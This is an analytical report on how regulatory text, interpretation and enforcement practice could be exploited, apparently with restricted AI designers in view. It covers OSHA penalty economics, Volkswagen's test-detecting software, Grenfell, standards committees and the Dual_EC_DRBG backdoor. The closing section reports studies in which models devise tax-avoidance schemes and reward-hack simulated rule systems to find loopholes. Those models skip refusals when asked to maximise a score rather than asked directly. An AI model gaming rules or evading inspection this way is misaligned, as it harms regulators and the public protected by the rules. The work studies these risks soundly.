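Under the directive, compliance is a complete defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. A manufacturer can escape liability for a dangerous valve if the law required that valve, but not if the law merely permitted it. A manufacturer may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this defence.

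### A published price for a life

Designers could use a public price for harm instead of expected liability, which would keep courts out of their calculations. American regulators already use such a price for deaths, called the value of a statistical life. They derive it mostly from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 workers gets an extra $910 a year for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. The Department of Transportation used that figure when Viscusi wrote, and had raised it above $13 million by 2023.

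With a published value *V*, the designer minimises the cost of precautions plus *pV* and no longer needs to know who will sue, which court will hear the case, or what will anger a jury. The developer can supply *V* as a number, which a restricted designer can use without knowing how economists estimated it.

A publicly set value for a life also keeps a company from choosing a convenient one. In 1973 an engineer at General Motors valued a death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing all fuel-fed fires was worth $2.20 per new car. Plaintiffs later argued that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. Viscusi calculates that at $7 million per life, in 2000 dollars, prevention was worth $77 per car. In 1973 dollars, that is about $20, more than twice the cost of moving the tank.

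The published value is an average, and some people would demand more than twice as much to accept the same risk. Workers can choose safer jobs, but someone who buys a car with a hidden defect hasn't chosen the risk. People also object more to losing safety they expected than to forgoing extra safety. In one study, shoppers would pay $1.04 more for an insecticide that reduced the risk of injury by 5 in 10,000. When the risk instead rose by 1 in 10,000, 77% refused to buy it, and the rest wanted $2.86 off, nearly 14 times as much per unit of risk. Viscusi is unsure whether this difference is rational, and would keep using the standard value unless someone shows that it is.

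Including a price for injuries in design decisions does not compensate the people who are injured. Without lawsuits, they would need insurance or a public fund.

The greatest difficulty is probably the designer's estimate of *p*. If our machine's designer reported a risk of 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the calculated expected harm would be only $50, which could justify omitting the guard. Lawsuits partly protect against this because they start from real accidents and can force a company to hand over its test results. Without lawsuits, someone else would have to check the estimate.

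Viscusi would keep lawsuits but protect honest analysis. If a company followed federal procedures, used the government's value of life and found that a safety feature was not worth its cost, it could present the analysis in its defence, but a plaintiff could not introduce it first. A company that skipped a feature its own analysis supported would get no protection. In a stronger version, the Department of Transportation would review and approve these analyses. A designer who could predict the reviewers' decisions well could then look for the lowest estimate of *p* that they would accept.

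## Written rules and how they are enforced

A lawsuit usually begins after someone has been hurt. An inspector can order a firm to fix a hazard before it causes an accident, but inspectors rarely visit most firms. The third layer of regulatory knowledge is about enforcement in practice: how often inspectors come, what they notice and what they do about it.

### From selection to appeal

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces federal workplace safety rules. Its machine guarding standard, which covers hazards such as exposed moving rollers, is among the ten that inspectors cite most often, according to OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics*.

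OSHA first has to choose which factories to inspect. It plans some inspections, targeting dangerous industries, and makes others in response to events such as a death or a worker's complaint. Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026* (2025) counted 17,170 planned inspections in fiscal year 2024, about half the total. OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* expects only 20–30% of inspections to be planned in fiscal 2027, so a factory's chance of being inspected will depend more on whether somebody reports it. The budget also bars most enforcement against firms with ten or fewer workers in industries with below-average injury rates, although OSHA can still respond to complaints and serious accidents there.

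The inspector then has to detect the violation, and may miss it because the machine is switched off that day or because the visit is about a chemical store at the other end of the site. An inspector who sees the bare rollers has some choice in how to respond, for example in judging whether the violation is serious and how likely it is to injure someone.

These judgements determine the penalty. Under the scale that Gilmore (2026), in *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update*, sets out, a serious violation starts at between $7,093 and $16,550, depending on how badly it could hurt someone and how probable that is. Employers with up to 25 workers can get 70% off, and a good record takes off another 20%. With OSHA's further discounts of 25% for good faith and 15% for a quick repair, the lowest penalty for a serious violation is

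$$\$7{,}093\times 0.30\times 0.80\times 0.75\times 0.85\approx \$1{,}085$$

At the other end, a wilful or repeated violation can cost $165,514.

The employer has 15 working days to contest the result before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body. OSHRC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget and Justification* (2026) records 1,615 new cases in fiscal 2025, or about one for every 19 inspections. The commission's judges disposed of 1,753 cases that year, only 23 of them after a hearing. Employers can ask the three-member commission for a further review, but it needs at least two members in office to decide a case. It never had two that year, and the only review that ended was settled by the parties. To predict its final penalty, a firm therefore needs to know how the government's lawyers negotiate, as well as what the rule requires.

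### Becker's expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break the law when they expect to be better off that way than by using their time and money differently. If *Y* is the income from an offence, *f* the punishment expressed in money, *p* the probability of conviction and *U* the value a person puts on income, the expected value of the offence is

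$$EU=p\,U(Y-f)+(1-p)\,U(Y)$$

A firm that cares only about its average profit will break the rule if doing so saves more than the expected penalty, *pf*.

EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* gives figures for *p* and *f* from the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, which campaigns for stricter enforcement. Federal OSHA has 618 inspectors, enough to visit each workplace once every 191 years, and its average penalty for a serious violation was $4,678 in fiscal 2025. Suppose the guard costs our factory $500 a year in upkeep and slower production. Even if an inspection were certain to reveal the missing guard, the expected penalty would be

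$$pf=\frac{1}{191}\times \$4{,}678\approx \$24\text{ a year}$$

To justify spending $500 a year on the guard, the penalty would have to be at least $95,500, almost six times the legal maximum for a serious violation. OSHA also planned to cut its inspections from 30,283 in fiscal 2025 to 20,855 in fiscal 2026. If the 191-year interval is based on the fiscal 2025 number, the planned cut would lengthen it to about 277 years and reduce the expected penalty to $17 a year.

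The average chance of inspection across all workplaces can mislead, since about half of OSHA's inspections are in construction. A complaint also makes an inspection more likely. If it gave our factory a 50% chance of one, the expected penalty would rise to $2,339 and the guard would be the cheaper choice. A system that minimised cost might therefore give more weight to whether workers complain than to the guard itself, and knowing what makes them complain would help it influence whether OSHA inspects. The law forbids employers to punish workers for complaining, but in fiscal 2025 open investigations into such retaliation were 151 days old on average.

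In Becker's model, a government can save money by hiring fewer inspectors and raising fines to match. Richard Posner, quoted in Friedman (1981), similarly held that the best penalty is the social cost of the act divided by the probability of imposing the penalty. Under this rule, if the bare rollers caused an expected $1,000 of harm a year, the penalty would be $191,000. Courts have not adopted the rule for punitive damages.

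Judges and police often think that making punishment more likely deters people more than making it more severe. In Becker's model, this is true only of people who like taking risks. A program that maximised average profit would respond equally to a doubling of the likelihood or the severity of punishment.

American senators used the same reasoning as Becker when they wrote to the Labor Department in early 2026. They warned that employers who don't expect hefty fines may be less likely to follow safety standards, and cited data showing $94 million in penalties, 47% below the level for comparable periods over 17 years (Insurance Journal, *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines*, 2026). The number of inspectors had also fallen, from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0*, 2026).

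### Why firms comply anyway

Many small factories guard their machines, although the formula predicts that hardly any would. The economist Winston Harrington described a similar puzzle in 1988. American regulators seldom inspected polluting plants and seldom fined the violators they found, but the plants still seemed to comply most of the time. He suggested that regulators could get this result by watching past offenders much more closely, so that a firm caught once loses more than the fine. The plants may have complied less than they seemed to, because much of the evidence came from their own reports.

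Firms also have reasons to comply that are not in the formula. A guard prevents injuries, which interrupt work, raise insurance premiums and lead to lawsuits, and many owners don't want their staff to get hurt. Reputation matters too. In 2020 the economist Matthew Johnson studied press releases in which OSHA named firms with large penalties. After a press release, other nearby workplaces in the same industry committed far fewer violations, and he estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect.

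Inspections improve safety more than their fines would suggest. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared Californian workplaces that the state regulator had chosen at random for inspection with similar workplaces it had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces. Random selection makes this better evidence than most in the field, because regulators usually inspect workplaces they already suspect.

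In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that inspectors should begin with persuasion, on the theory that most firms will cooperate if officials treat them well. If a firm refuses to improve, the inspector moves to warnings, then to fines, and finally to closing the business, but eases off once the firm cooperates. Ethnographic studies have found this approach harder to apply in practice. Loyens et al. describe how firms tend to see inspectors as more punitive than the inspectors intend, and list inconsistent decisions among the risks.

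Peter May and Robert Wood examined inconsistency among building inspectors in *At the Regulatory Front Lines* (2003). They surveyed homebuilders in western Washington State about how inspectors treated them, including how strictly inspectors applied the rules and how much help they gave. An inspector's style had little direct effect on compliance, but it had an indirect effect through builders' knowledge of the code and willingness to cooperate. These effects were weaker when builders dealt with inspectors whose styles differed. A survey in one region can't establish cause and effect, since inspectors may also treat careful builders better. But if style works partly by teaching people the code, a designer that already knows the code thoroughly should be at little disadvantage when it doesn't know the inspector.

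### Volkswagen's diesel software

For decades, regulators measured car emissions mostly in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published schedule of speeds. From about 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected these test conditions from data such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs.

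In 2013, researchers from West Virginia University drove three diesel cars fitted with portable emissions instruments. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work, and the results came out in May 2014. One Volkswagen exceeded the American emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, but a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015 and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

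In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Buying back cars and compensating owners cost it much more, and American and German courts sentenced several employees to prison. The penalties alone come to about $7,300 for each of the 590,000 cars involved in the United States. If cheating saved a hypothetical $500 per car, it would have been profitable on average only if the chance of being caught was below about 7%. Volkswagen's managers may have believed the chance was that low, or may never have made such a calculation.

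The cheat needed very little institutional knowledge. The test procedure was public, and a car can be driven on rollers without turning the steering wheel. A search program set to maximise power and fuel economy while passing the laboratory test could find the same trick from the written procedure and the car's sensor data, without any information about how regulators behave. Withholding facts about officials would therefore not have prevented it. Regulators responded by making the test harder to recognise. Within days of the scandal, American regulators announced that they would add tests without describing them in advance, and in 2017 the European Union began to require measurements on the road.

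### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire that started in a kitchen spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the walls with insulation and panels made of polyethylene between thin sheets of aluminium. In its final report, published in September 2024, the public inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the firms that made and sold these products.

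Arconic, which made the panels, could supply them flat for riveting or folded into boxes called cassettes, which were used at Grenfell. According to the inquiry, Arconic knew from tests from 2005 onwards that the cassettes burned much more dangerously than the flat panels, and deliberately concealed this. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, put its product through a large fire test in 2014 on a wall that also contained fire-resisting boards in critical places, then did not mention the boards in its marketing. Kingspan, whose insulation covered a small part of the tower, had for years relied on a 2005 test of one particular wall to sell its product for tall buildings in general, even though it had since changed the product and later tests had gone badly.

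Arconic has rejected any claim that it sold an unsafe product. Kingspan did not make the panels, and it points out that the inquiry identified them as the main reason the fire spread.

The organisations that should have caught this depended on the manufacturers for business. The inquiry found that staff at the Building Research Establishment, which ran the fire tests, had advised Kingspan and Celotex on how best to meet the test criteria. The British Board of Agrément certified the panels without seeing the damaging cassette results, which Arconic had not supplied. A body representing council inspectors accepted manufacturers' suggested wording for its own certificates.

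The local council's building control officer for the refurbishment was overworked and inadequately trained. The inquiry found that the council issued a completion certificate without properly scrutinising the design or the materials. The record doesn't suggest that any firm needed to exploit the officer's workload to hide problems. People at each stage relied on approval from an earlier one.

The law required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", but official guidance let many designers treat a surface rating called Class 0 as enough. A panel with an aluminium face could earn this rating even if its core burned fiercely, so a designer could follow the accepted interpretation in good faith and still break the law. A government-funded test in 2001 showed how violently such panels could burn, but officials did not act on it.

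England banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new tall residential buildings in 2018. A new Building Safety Regulator took over building control for such buildings in 2023, so developers can no longer choose their own inspector. They need the regulator's approval before construction starts and again before anyone moves in. In February 2025, the government accepted all of the Grenfell Tower inquiry's recommendations, some of them only in principle, and the next month it removed the Class 0 fire rating from its guidance. The stricter reviews have been slow, and in 2025 many developers waited more than twice the 12-week target for permission to build.

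### Text, interpretation and enforcement as hazards

A designer can learn from the text what to build, from accepted interpretation what will pass, and from enforcement practice what it can get away with. This suggests a neat rule for restricted designers, which is to provide the text and the interpretations and to withhold everything about enforcement. But the cases don't fit it neatly:

| Layer | What an honest designer needs from it | How a dishonest designer can use it | Case |
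|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | What to build and how to test it | Perform well only under the published test conditions | Volkswagen |
| Accepted interpretation | Which reading and evidence officials accept | Present a bad product in the form that passes | Insulation tests before Grenfell |
| Enforcement practice | Which deviations officials permit, and how well other people comply | Break rules where nobody looks | The unguarded machine |

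An honest designer needs the text of the rules and their interpretations, although both can cause serious harm, but can mostly work without enforcement statistics. Such a designer would fit the guard whether OSHA inspected every week or every 191 years, because the rollers are equally dangerous either way. A designer who changes a design only because the inspection rate has changed is probably trying to avoid penalties rather than injuries.

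Officials routinely waive some rules because literal compliance would be impossible or unsafe. Suppose a rule requires a railing at the edge of a roof. A repair near the edge takes ten minutes, but installing and removing a railing would keep workers at the same edge for two hours. A designer that knew only the text would put them in more danger. Under American law, an employer can defend itself by showing that compliance was infeasible or would have created a greater hazard, though it generally also has to show that it used whatever other protection was available.

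Some OSHA rules refer to industry standards from around 1970. An employer that follows a newer edition breaks the rule as written, but inspectors treat this as a trivial deviation and impose no penalty if the newer edition protects workers at least as well. A machine designer who knew only the text of the rule might reject a better guard in favour of one that follows the old standard.

Honest design therefore needs some knowledge of enforcement. A designer could use this knowledge openly, unlike the harmful kind. The roofer can explain to an inspector why there is no railing, but the factory owner can't defend the bare rollers by saying that inspectors rarely come. A restricted designer could follow the text, flag any requirement that seems dangerous or impossible, and ask for permission to depart from it. This won't always work, because an official who has quietly tolerated a sensible departure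 for years may refuse to approve it in writing for fear of being blamed if something goes wrong.

An honest designer also has to allow for other people's violations. At Grenfell, many flat doors lacked working self-closing devices, which helped smoke spread. An engineer who assumes that every fire door will close because the rules require it will overestimate how long the stairs stay clear of smoke. To allow for this, a designer could use a figure such as the share of doors that surveys find broken, and would not need to know which landlords escape inspection or why.

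Sorting this material would take work because OSHA's manual for inspectors covers both the harmless deviations they should leave unpunished and the reductions that make penalties small. The agency also publishes its inspection plans in its budget, so a model trained on public documents would probably learn how rarely inspectors visit unless its developers removed those pages.

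## Standards committees and standard-essential patents

Firms also help write technical rules, through committees like the one that added tall timber to the American building code. A firm that gets its own invention into a standard can collect royalties from every competitor that follows the standard, if it holds a standard-essential patent. Anyone who implements the standard must either license such a patent or infringe it.

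### From proposal to licence

3GPP, a partnership of seven standards bodies from Asia, Europe and North America, writes the specifications for mobile phone networks. Suppose a company has invented a way for phones to use less power while they wait for data, and wants 3GPP to adopt it.

To get an invention into a standard, a company must fit it into a work item, an approved drafting task. If no suitable work item exists, 3GPP (2025) requires at least four members to support a new one. The company's engineers then submit a contribution, a document that proposes specific wording. A working group discusses it, and rivals may ask for changes or offer alternatives.

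If the working group agrees to the change, a plenary meeting must then approve it. *What SA#112 decided* (2026) counts 689 change requests at a single plenary, so delegates probably can't examine most of them closely. Both levels try to reach consensus, meaning that no important part of the interests concerned maintains its opposition on a substantial issue. If they fail, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast. The regional bodies then publish the approved text as their own standards.

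The company should apply for its patent before it submits the contribution, because making an invention public can prevent anyone from patenting it later. At every meeting, the chair uses the script in 3GPP's *Call for IPR (Meetings)* to remind members to declare patents that are likely to become essential. Most owners send their declarations to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), so in practice its policy governs them worldwide, according to JD Supra's *DISCLOSURES OF ESSENTIAL PATENTS TO SDOs*. ETSI asks each owner to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, but it doesn't check whether a declared patent is essential.

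Deciding whether a patent is essential requires comparing its wording with that of the standard. If the standard says that a phone "shall" use a company's patented power-saving method, every manufacturer needs a licence. If it says "may", a manufacturer can leave the method out, so the committee's choice of word can determine the patent's value.

If a manufacturer refuses to pay, the patent owner can sue. The court decides whether the patent is valid and whether the manufacturer infringes it, and sometimes sets the royalty.

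### A royalty of 9.56 cents

Before a committee chooses a technology, its inventor competes with the alternatives. Suppose a power-saving method is worth 10 cents more per phone than the next best one. Manufacturers would pay at most 10 cents extra for it. But once they have designed their phones around the standard, switching might cost them $3 per phone, and the patent owner could demand much more. The promise to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms is meant to keep the royalty close to what the invention itself is worth.

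In 2013 an American judge, James Holderman, had to put a number on this for Innovatio, a company that owned 19 patents essential to Wi-Fi. Innovatio wanted a share of the price of finished products such as laptops. The judge started instead from the average price of a Wi-Fi chip, $14.85, and the chip maker's average profit, 12.1%. He estimated that about 3,000 patents were essential to Wi-Fi. Research on electronics patents suggested that the best tenth held 84% of the total value, and he placed all 19 of Innovatio's patents among the best 300:

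$$\$14.85\times 12.1\%\times 84\%\times\frac{19}{300}\approx \$0.0956$$

The royalty was therefore 9.56 cents per chip. If the judge had treated the patents as average, their owner would have received 19/3,000 of the profit, or about 1.1 cents per chip. Technical merit and the number of patents both made a large difference. An owner with 38 patents of the same rank would have received twice as much, which gives firms a reason to collect as many as they can.

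### Merit and attendance

Rysman and Simcoe, in *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard Setting Organizations*, measured the importance of an invention by how often later patents cited it. They studied 724 US patents that firms had disclosed to four standards bodies, including the IEEE, which writes the Wi-Fi standards, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols. Even before disclosure, these patents received about twice as many citations as average ones. Disclosure raised the rate by a further 19% to 47%, depending on how the model treated the two years before disclosure. In a combined estimate, the selection of important inventions accounted for about 80% of the difference from average patents, and disclosure accounted for about 20%.

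This suggests that committees are fairly good at recognising merit and also add to the value of what they choose. But Rysman and Simcoe are cautious about cause and effect because citations began to rise about two years before disclosure, so some of the inventions may have been gaining importance anyway. The records also don't show which disclosed patents ended up in a standard.

Other research shows what firms do to get a patent included in a standard. In *Just-in-time inventions and the development of standards*, Kang and Bekkers (2013) examined the first 77 meetings on W-CDMA and LTE, the main 3G and 4G standards, held over more than 12 years. They linked 939 participants to their patents and compared these with patents from people who did not attend, using more than 14,000 patents in total. Firms filed patents that they later declared essential at a much higher rate just before and during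 meetings than at other times, and these patents had considerably lower technical merit. The practice was concentrated among vertically integrated firms and the leaders in the previous generation of technology.

*Just-in-time patents and the development of standards* (2015) concludes that many firms apply for weak patents just before a meeting and then send the inventors to negotiate them into the standard. In *Patents in Standards and Innovation*, Kang (2014) recounts how a former research director used to send staff to meetings. In the hotel room afterwards, they would combine other participants' ideas and immediately prepare patent applications on the results.

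The timing of the patent filings alone could be innocent, since an honest inventor also has to file before contributing. Contributions to 3GPP's *TSG SA Meeting #110* (2025), for example, were due a week before it began. The patents' lower merit is harder to explain this way, although a deadline might lead honest engineers to patent small improvements they would otherwise have developed further.

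Kang also cites earlier research that found technically valuable patents were more likely to be declared essential, but the owner's active participation was a much better predictor. Delegates can trade votes, and firms in private alliances are more likely to get their technology accepted. An outstanding invention may succeed without these advantages, but who takes part probably matters more when several solutions would work about equally well.

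### Rambus

Rambus, an American designer of memory technology, applied for a broad patent in 1990 and joined JEDEC, the industry body for memory chip standards, in 1992. While its staff attended JEDEC meetings, Rambus worked on amending its applications to cover features the other members were discussing, and did not tell them. It left in 1996, and from 2000 it sued manufacturers whose chips followed the JEDEC standards.

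In 2002 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, brought a case against Rambus, arguing that it had gained market power by deceiving the committee. Rambus replied that its technology was better and that JEDEC would have chosen it anyway. Rysman and Simcoe point out that this is the same distinction between selecting an important technology and making it important. The FTC found against Rambus in 2006 and later capped its royalties.

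In April 2008 a federal appeals court set aside the FTC's decision against Rambus. The FTC had concluded that, if Rambus had disclosed its plans, JEDEC would have either chosen another technology or demanded a promise of reasonable royalties. The court held that losing such a promise was not enough for an antitrust violation, because deception that only lets a firm charge more doesn't exclude its competitors. It also doubted that JEDEC's vague rules had required Rambus to disclose as much as the FTC claimed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2009, and the FTC dropped it. In Europe, Rambus agreed in December 2009 to limit its royalties for five years, without a finding that it had broken the law.

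A committee is therefore safer with a precise disclosure rule than with a general expectation of good faith. Even with a precise rule, manufacturers must still work out which of thousands of declared patents they need. Linklaters' *EU SEP Regulation battle escalates* describes the European Commission's 2023 proposal for a public register and random checks of essentiality. In early 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Pinsent Masons' *EU drops standard essential patent reform plans*. Wolters Kluwer's *Restoring Balance in SEPs Governance* reports that patent owners welcomed the withdrawal and companies that need licences criticised it.

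The formal withdrawal followed in October 2025. In November, the European Parliament asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul it, after members backed the lawsuit by 334 votes to 294 (Euronews, 2025). Parliament has to prove that the Commission exceeded its powers, which MLex calls a high bar. Even if Parliament wins, governments would still have to agree on the proposal.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Whoever writes a standard can also gain influence unrelated to royalties. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four methods for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones.

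The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, where it is easy to multiply a point by a whole number but practically impossible to work backwards to the number. At each step the generator has a secret number *r*. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of *rQ*, and the x-coordinate of *rP* becomes its next internal state. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Then

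$$d(rQ)=r(dQ)=rP$$

In the most common version, the output leaves out only 16 bits of the coordinate. The output looks almost random to anyone who doesn't know *d*, but an eavesdropper who does can try all 65,536 values of the missing bits, recover *rQ*, multiply it by *d* and predict everything the generator will produce next.

During the drafting, a NIST cryptographer asked where *Q* had come from and learned that the NSA did not want its origin discussed publicly. Two researchers at Certicom, a cryptography company, described the possible back door in a patent application in 2005. Others showed in 2006 that the output was slightly biased. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft demonstrated the possible back door at a major conference, but did not claim that the NSA knew *d*. The method was much slower than the other three, but NIST kept it. The standard explained how users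 could generate their own points, but a product had to use the published ones to get government certification.

In September 2013, newspapers reported on the NSA's efforts to weaken encryption standards, drawing on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One document described how the agency had become the sole editor of a standard. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG. It removed the algorithm from the draft revision of its standard in April 2014 and from the final version in 2015. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept *d*. But intruders later showed that the danger was real when they replaced *Q* in Juniper Networks' firewall software, apparently with a point of their own.

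NIST's outside reviewers concluded that it had relied too heavily on the NSA's expertise. If a committee requires authors to derive a standard's constants through a public procedure that anyone can repeat, it can guard against back doors in those constants without having to judge the authors' motives.

### What good proposals alone would give their owner

Suppose a restricted designer produced excellent proposals for phone standards and knew nothing about 3GPP's members. Its owner could patent the proposals and send experienced delegates to argue for them. The system wouldn't have a handle on the committee, but it would still help its owner gain royalties and a head start on products. To succeed in the committee without those delegates, it would need to know more:

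| Knowledge | Example at 3GPP | Does it need a human model? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | When contributions are due, and when to file a patent | No, the calendar is public |
| Voting rules | A member can vote from its second face-to-face meeting, and loses the right after missing three in a row | No, the rules are public |
| Coalitions | Which rivals would support a work item or accept a compromise | Yes |

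A system can also use public rules to influence a decision by combining them with predictions about members. If members have to choose between options A and B, the chair decides which to put to a vote first. Suppose 25 of 100 voters would accept only A, 25 only B, and 50 either. Each option would get 75 votes, so whichever comes first wins. A system that could predict these preferences could calculate that persuading the chair mattered more than improving the proposal.

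The hotel-room strategy requires less knowledge of people. Fifty contributions form 1,225 pairs, and a system could search every pair for a patentable combination overnight without any information about the delegates. American law requires a human inventor, so a person would have to contribute substantially to each invention. A developer could limit the practice further by blocking the system's access to contributions submitted to current meetings.

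Committee rules also limit what a patent owner can do with good proposals. A company must join one of the regional standards bodies before it can take part in 3GPP. A corporate group can cast at most 16 votes, however many subsidiaries it registers. If 100 members vote, a proposal needs 71 votes to pass, so one group falls far short of passing it alone, but two groups with 16 votes each could block it.

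Competition law restricts how firms recruit support in votes on standards. In 1980 a maker of plastic electrical conduit asked the National Fire Protection Association to allow its product in buildings. Steel conduit makers signed up 230 new members, paid for them to attend the annual meeting, and defeated the proposal by 394 votes to 390. The association found that they had broken none of its rules, but in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt this conduct from competition law and upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies. A system given only the association's rules might have recommended recruiting members this way.

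### AI-written contributions

Standards bodies are only starting to deal with text from language models. In February 2026 an IETF participant complained that a couple of working groups were receiving "AI slop" emails. Moriarty (2026) replied that reading a student's AI-written assignment usually takes her significantly longer than it took the student to produce. The imbalance is worse in a committee, where many people read the same text. If 100 delegates each spend ten minutes reading a contribution that a model wrote in one minute, they spend nearly 17 hours in total.

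One participant suggested that people submitting drafts should tick one box if they had used AI and another if they had personally verified the result. John, another participant, expected those who submit the worst drafts to lie, for example because an employer pays a bonus for each published standard. Some wanted the IETF to refuse AI-generated text, but others doubted that it could do more than ask contributors to declare it. Levine (2026) shared a concern that people who prompt a model can't know whether its output infringes someone else's rights.

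Farrell and Feng (2026) observe in *LLM Email Discussions*, a discussion draft from August, that the IETF community still has no shared norms for AI assistance. The Wireless Innovation Forum already has a narrower policy in force, the *Policy On Notification Concerning AI Generated Content* (2023), under which chairs remind participants that the forum's intellectual property rules also cover AI-generated contributions.

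A 2025 proposal at 3GPP about its drafting tools defines a contributor as a person but counts automated text processing tools among the readers of a specification. A company could satisfy the definition of a contributor by having a delegate submit whatever text its AI model generated.

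## What an AI system could do with regulatory knowledge

Knowing how a regulator decides gives an AI system influence only if the system can act on that knowledge. Similarly, a firm that knows exactly how a standards committee votes still needs a delegate at the meeting. The AI system has to find a gap in the rules or the official who decides, choose an action, have the standing, money or access to take it, and then keep anyone from reversing the result.

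Suppose a regulator is considering a ban on gas heaters, and a manufacturer asks an AI system to keep its heater on sale:

| Step | What knowledge adds | What knowledge cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Find a gap or a deciding official | An exemption that covers the heater, or the board member whose vote is in doubt | Facts nobody has written down, such as what that member thinks this week |
| Choose an action | Which redesign or argument is likely to succeed | Certainty, since officials can change their minds |
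| Take the action | Whom to approach, and by what deadline | A vote, a budget, or the right to submit documents |
| Escape correction | What reviewers check and how long an appeal takes | Power over courts, legislatures and the press |

People went through similar steps, without any AI, in Australia's dual citizenship crisis of 2017. The constitution had barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901, and anyone could read the clause. People identified politicians who might be ineligible by combining the clause with other countries' citizenship laws and the politicians' family histories. Raising a case publicly took little money or authority, but only the High Court could settle who lost their seats. It disqualified the deputy prime minister, Barnaby Joyce, in October, and he won his seat back at a by-election five weeks later.

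The developer of an AI system can also face correction. *OpenAI lawsuit* (Lecher, 2026) reported in November that California was suing OpenAI over a hack by one of its AI agents.

### Finding gaps in the law

*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) uses the Australian case to define a new kind of risk. In software security, a zero-day is a flaw unknown to the program's maker. A legal zero-day is an undiscovered flaw in the law that, once found, would seriously disrupt government or society immediately, without a lawsuit, and would take weeks or months to fix. The Australian case fits this definition imperfectly, because Joyce stayed in office until the court ruled.

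To test whether AI models can find such flaws, volunteer lawyers planted them in real legislation. In one puzzle, a lawyer slightly narrowed some definitions, so that the law no longer prohibited conduct it was meant to stop. The models were given the original and altered texts and had to explain the flaw. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the six models, at 10%, and o4-mini scored lowest, at 1.9%. The margin of error on the highest score was 13.5 percentage points, so the ranking is weak evidence of which models are better. The puzzles were easier than real law because the lawyers had cut the legislation down to the relevant parts, but also harder because each had only one accepted answer, while a real legal system may contain many flaws.

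Models did better on tax. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, reconstructed 36 known American tax-avoidance schemes, mostly from a public register kept by the tax authority. They gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a scheme. A tax lawyer judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a workable one in 11 of the 36 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It gives one investor in a fund most of a paper loss and the others most of the matching gain.

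The models were much worse at recognising a scheme that would fail. When the researchers replaced one step in each of the 36 schemes so that it could not work, Claude Sonnet 4 still called 20 of them at least arguable, and OpenAI's o3 did so for 12. A taxpayer would therefore need an expert to sort the good ideas from the bad, and many of these experts charge more than $1,000 an hour. People had also picked out the relevant provisions beforehand from hundreds of thousands of pages of tax law, which is a large part of finding a gap.

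All these scores come from models that newer ones have replaced, and such results can go out of date quickly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested how models apply rules that have chains of exceptions, and the failures it recorded in March 2026 had largely disappeared from current models within months. But applying a rule correctly is easier than finding a gap in it, so this doesn't show how today's models would do on the lawyers' puzzles.

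Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant newer experiment, described in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, they took a real set of rules and removed the later amendments that had closed known loopholes. A fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B, read the rules and the scoring scheme and wrote a plan. A simulator turned the plan into actions and scored the outcome, and training rewarded plans with higher scores. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system patched it, and the model had to find another way to score well.

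The model's plans matched 61% of the real amendments, although nobody had told it to look for loopholes. In a simulation of airline ticketing, a single plan touched on nine of the ten loopholes that airlines later closed. Memorization may explain some of this, because travellers have for years discussed tricks such as getting off at a stopover. The same model without the extra training matched 54% when it wrote many plans, so most of the ability was present before that training.

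Fictional settings are a better test of whether a model needs memorized knowledge of real institutions. In 20 such settings with planted loopholes, the trained model found 52% of the loopholes and the untrained one, again writing many plans, found 61%, so this knowledge was evidently not necessary. But these were simulations, and a written plan must still go through several steps before it changes a decision. The growing list of patches also gave the model hints about what kind of weakness to look for.

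Ordinary safeguards did little in these simulations. Models often refused when asked outright for loopholes, but almost never when asked to maximise a score. With penalties 20 times larger, the model took longer to find its first loophole, but the number it eventually found did not fall greatly.

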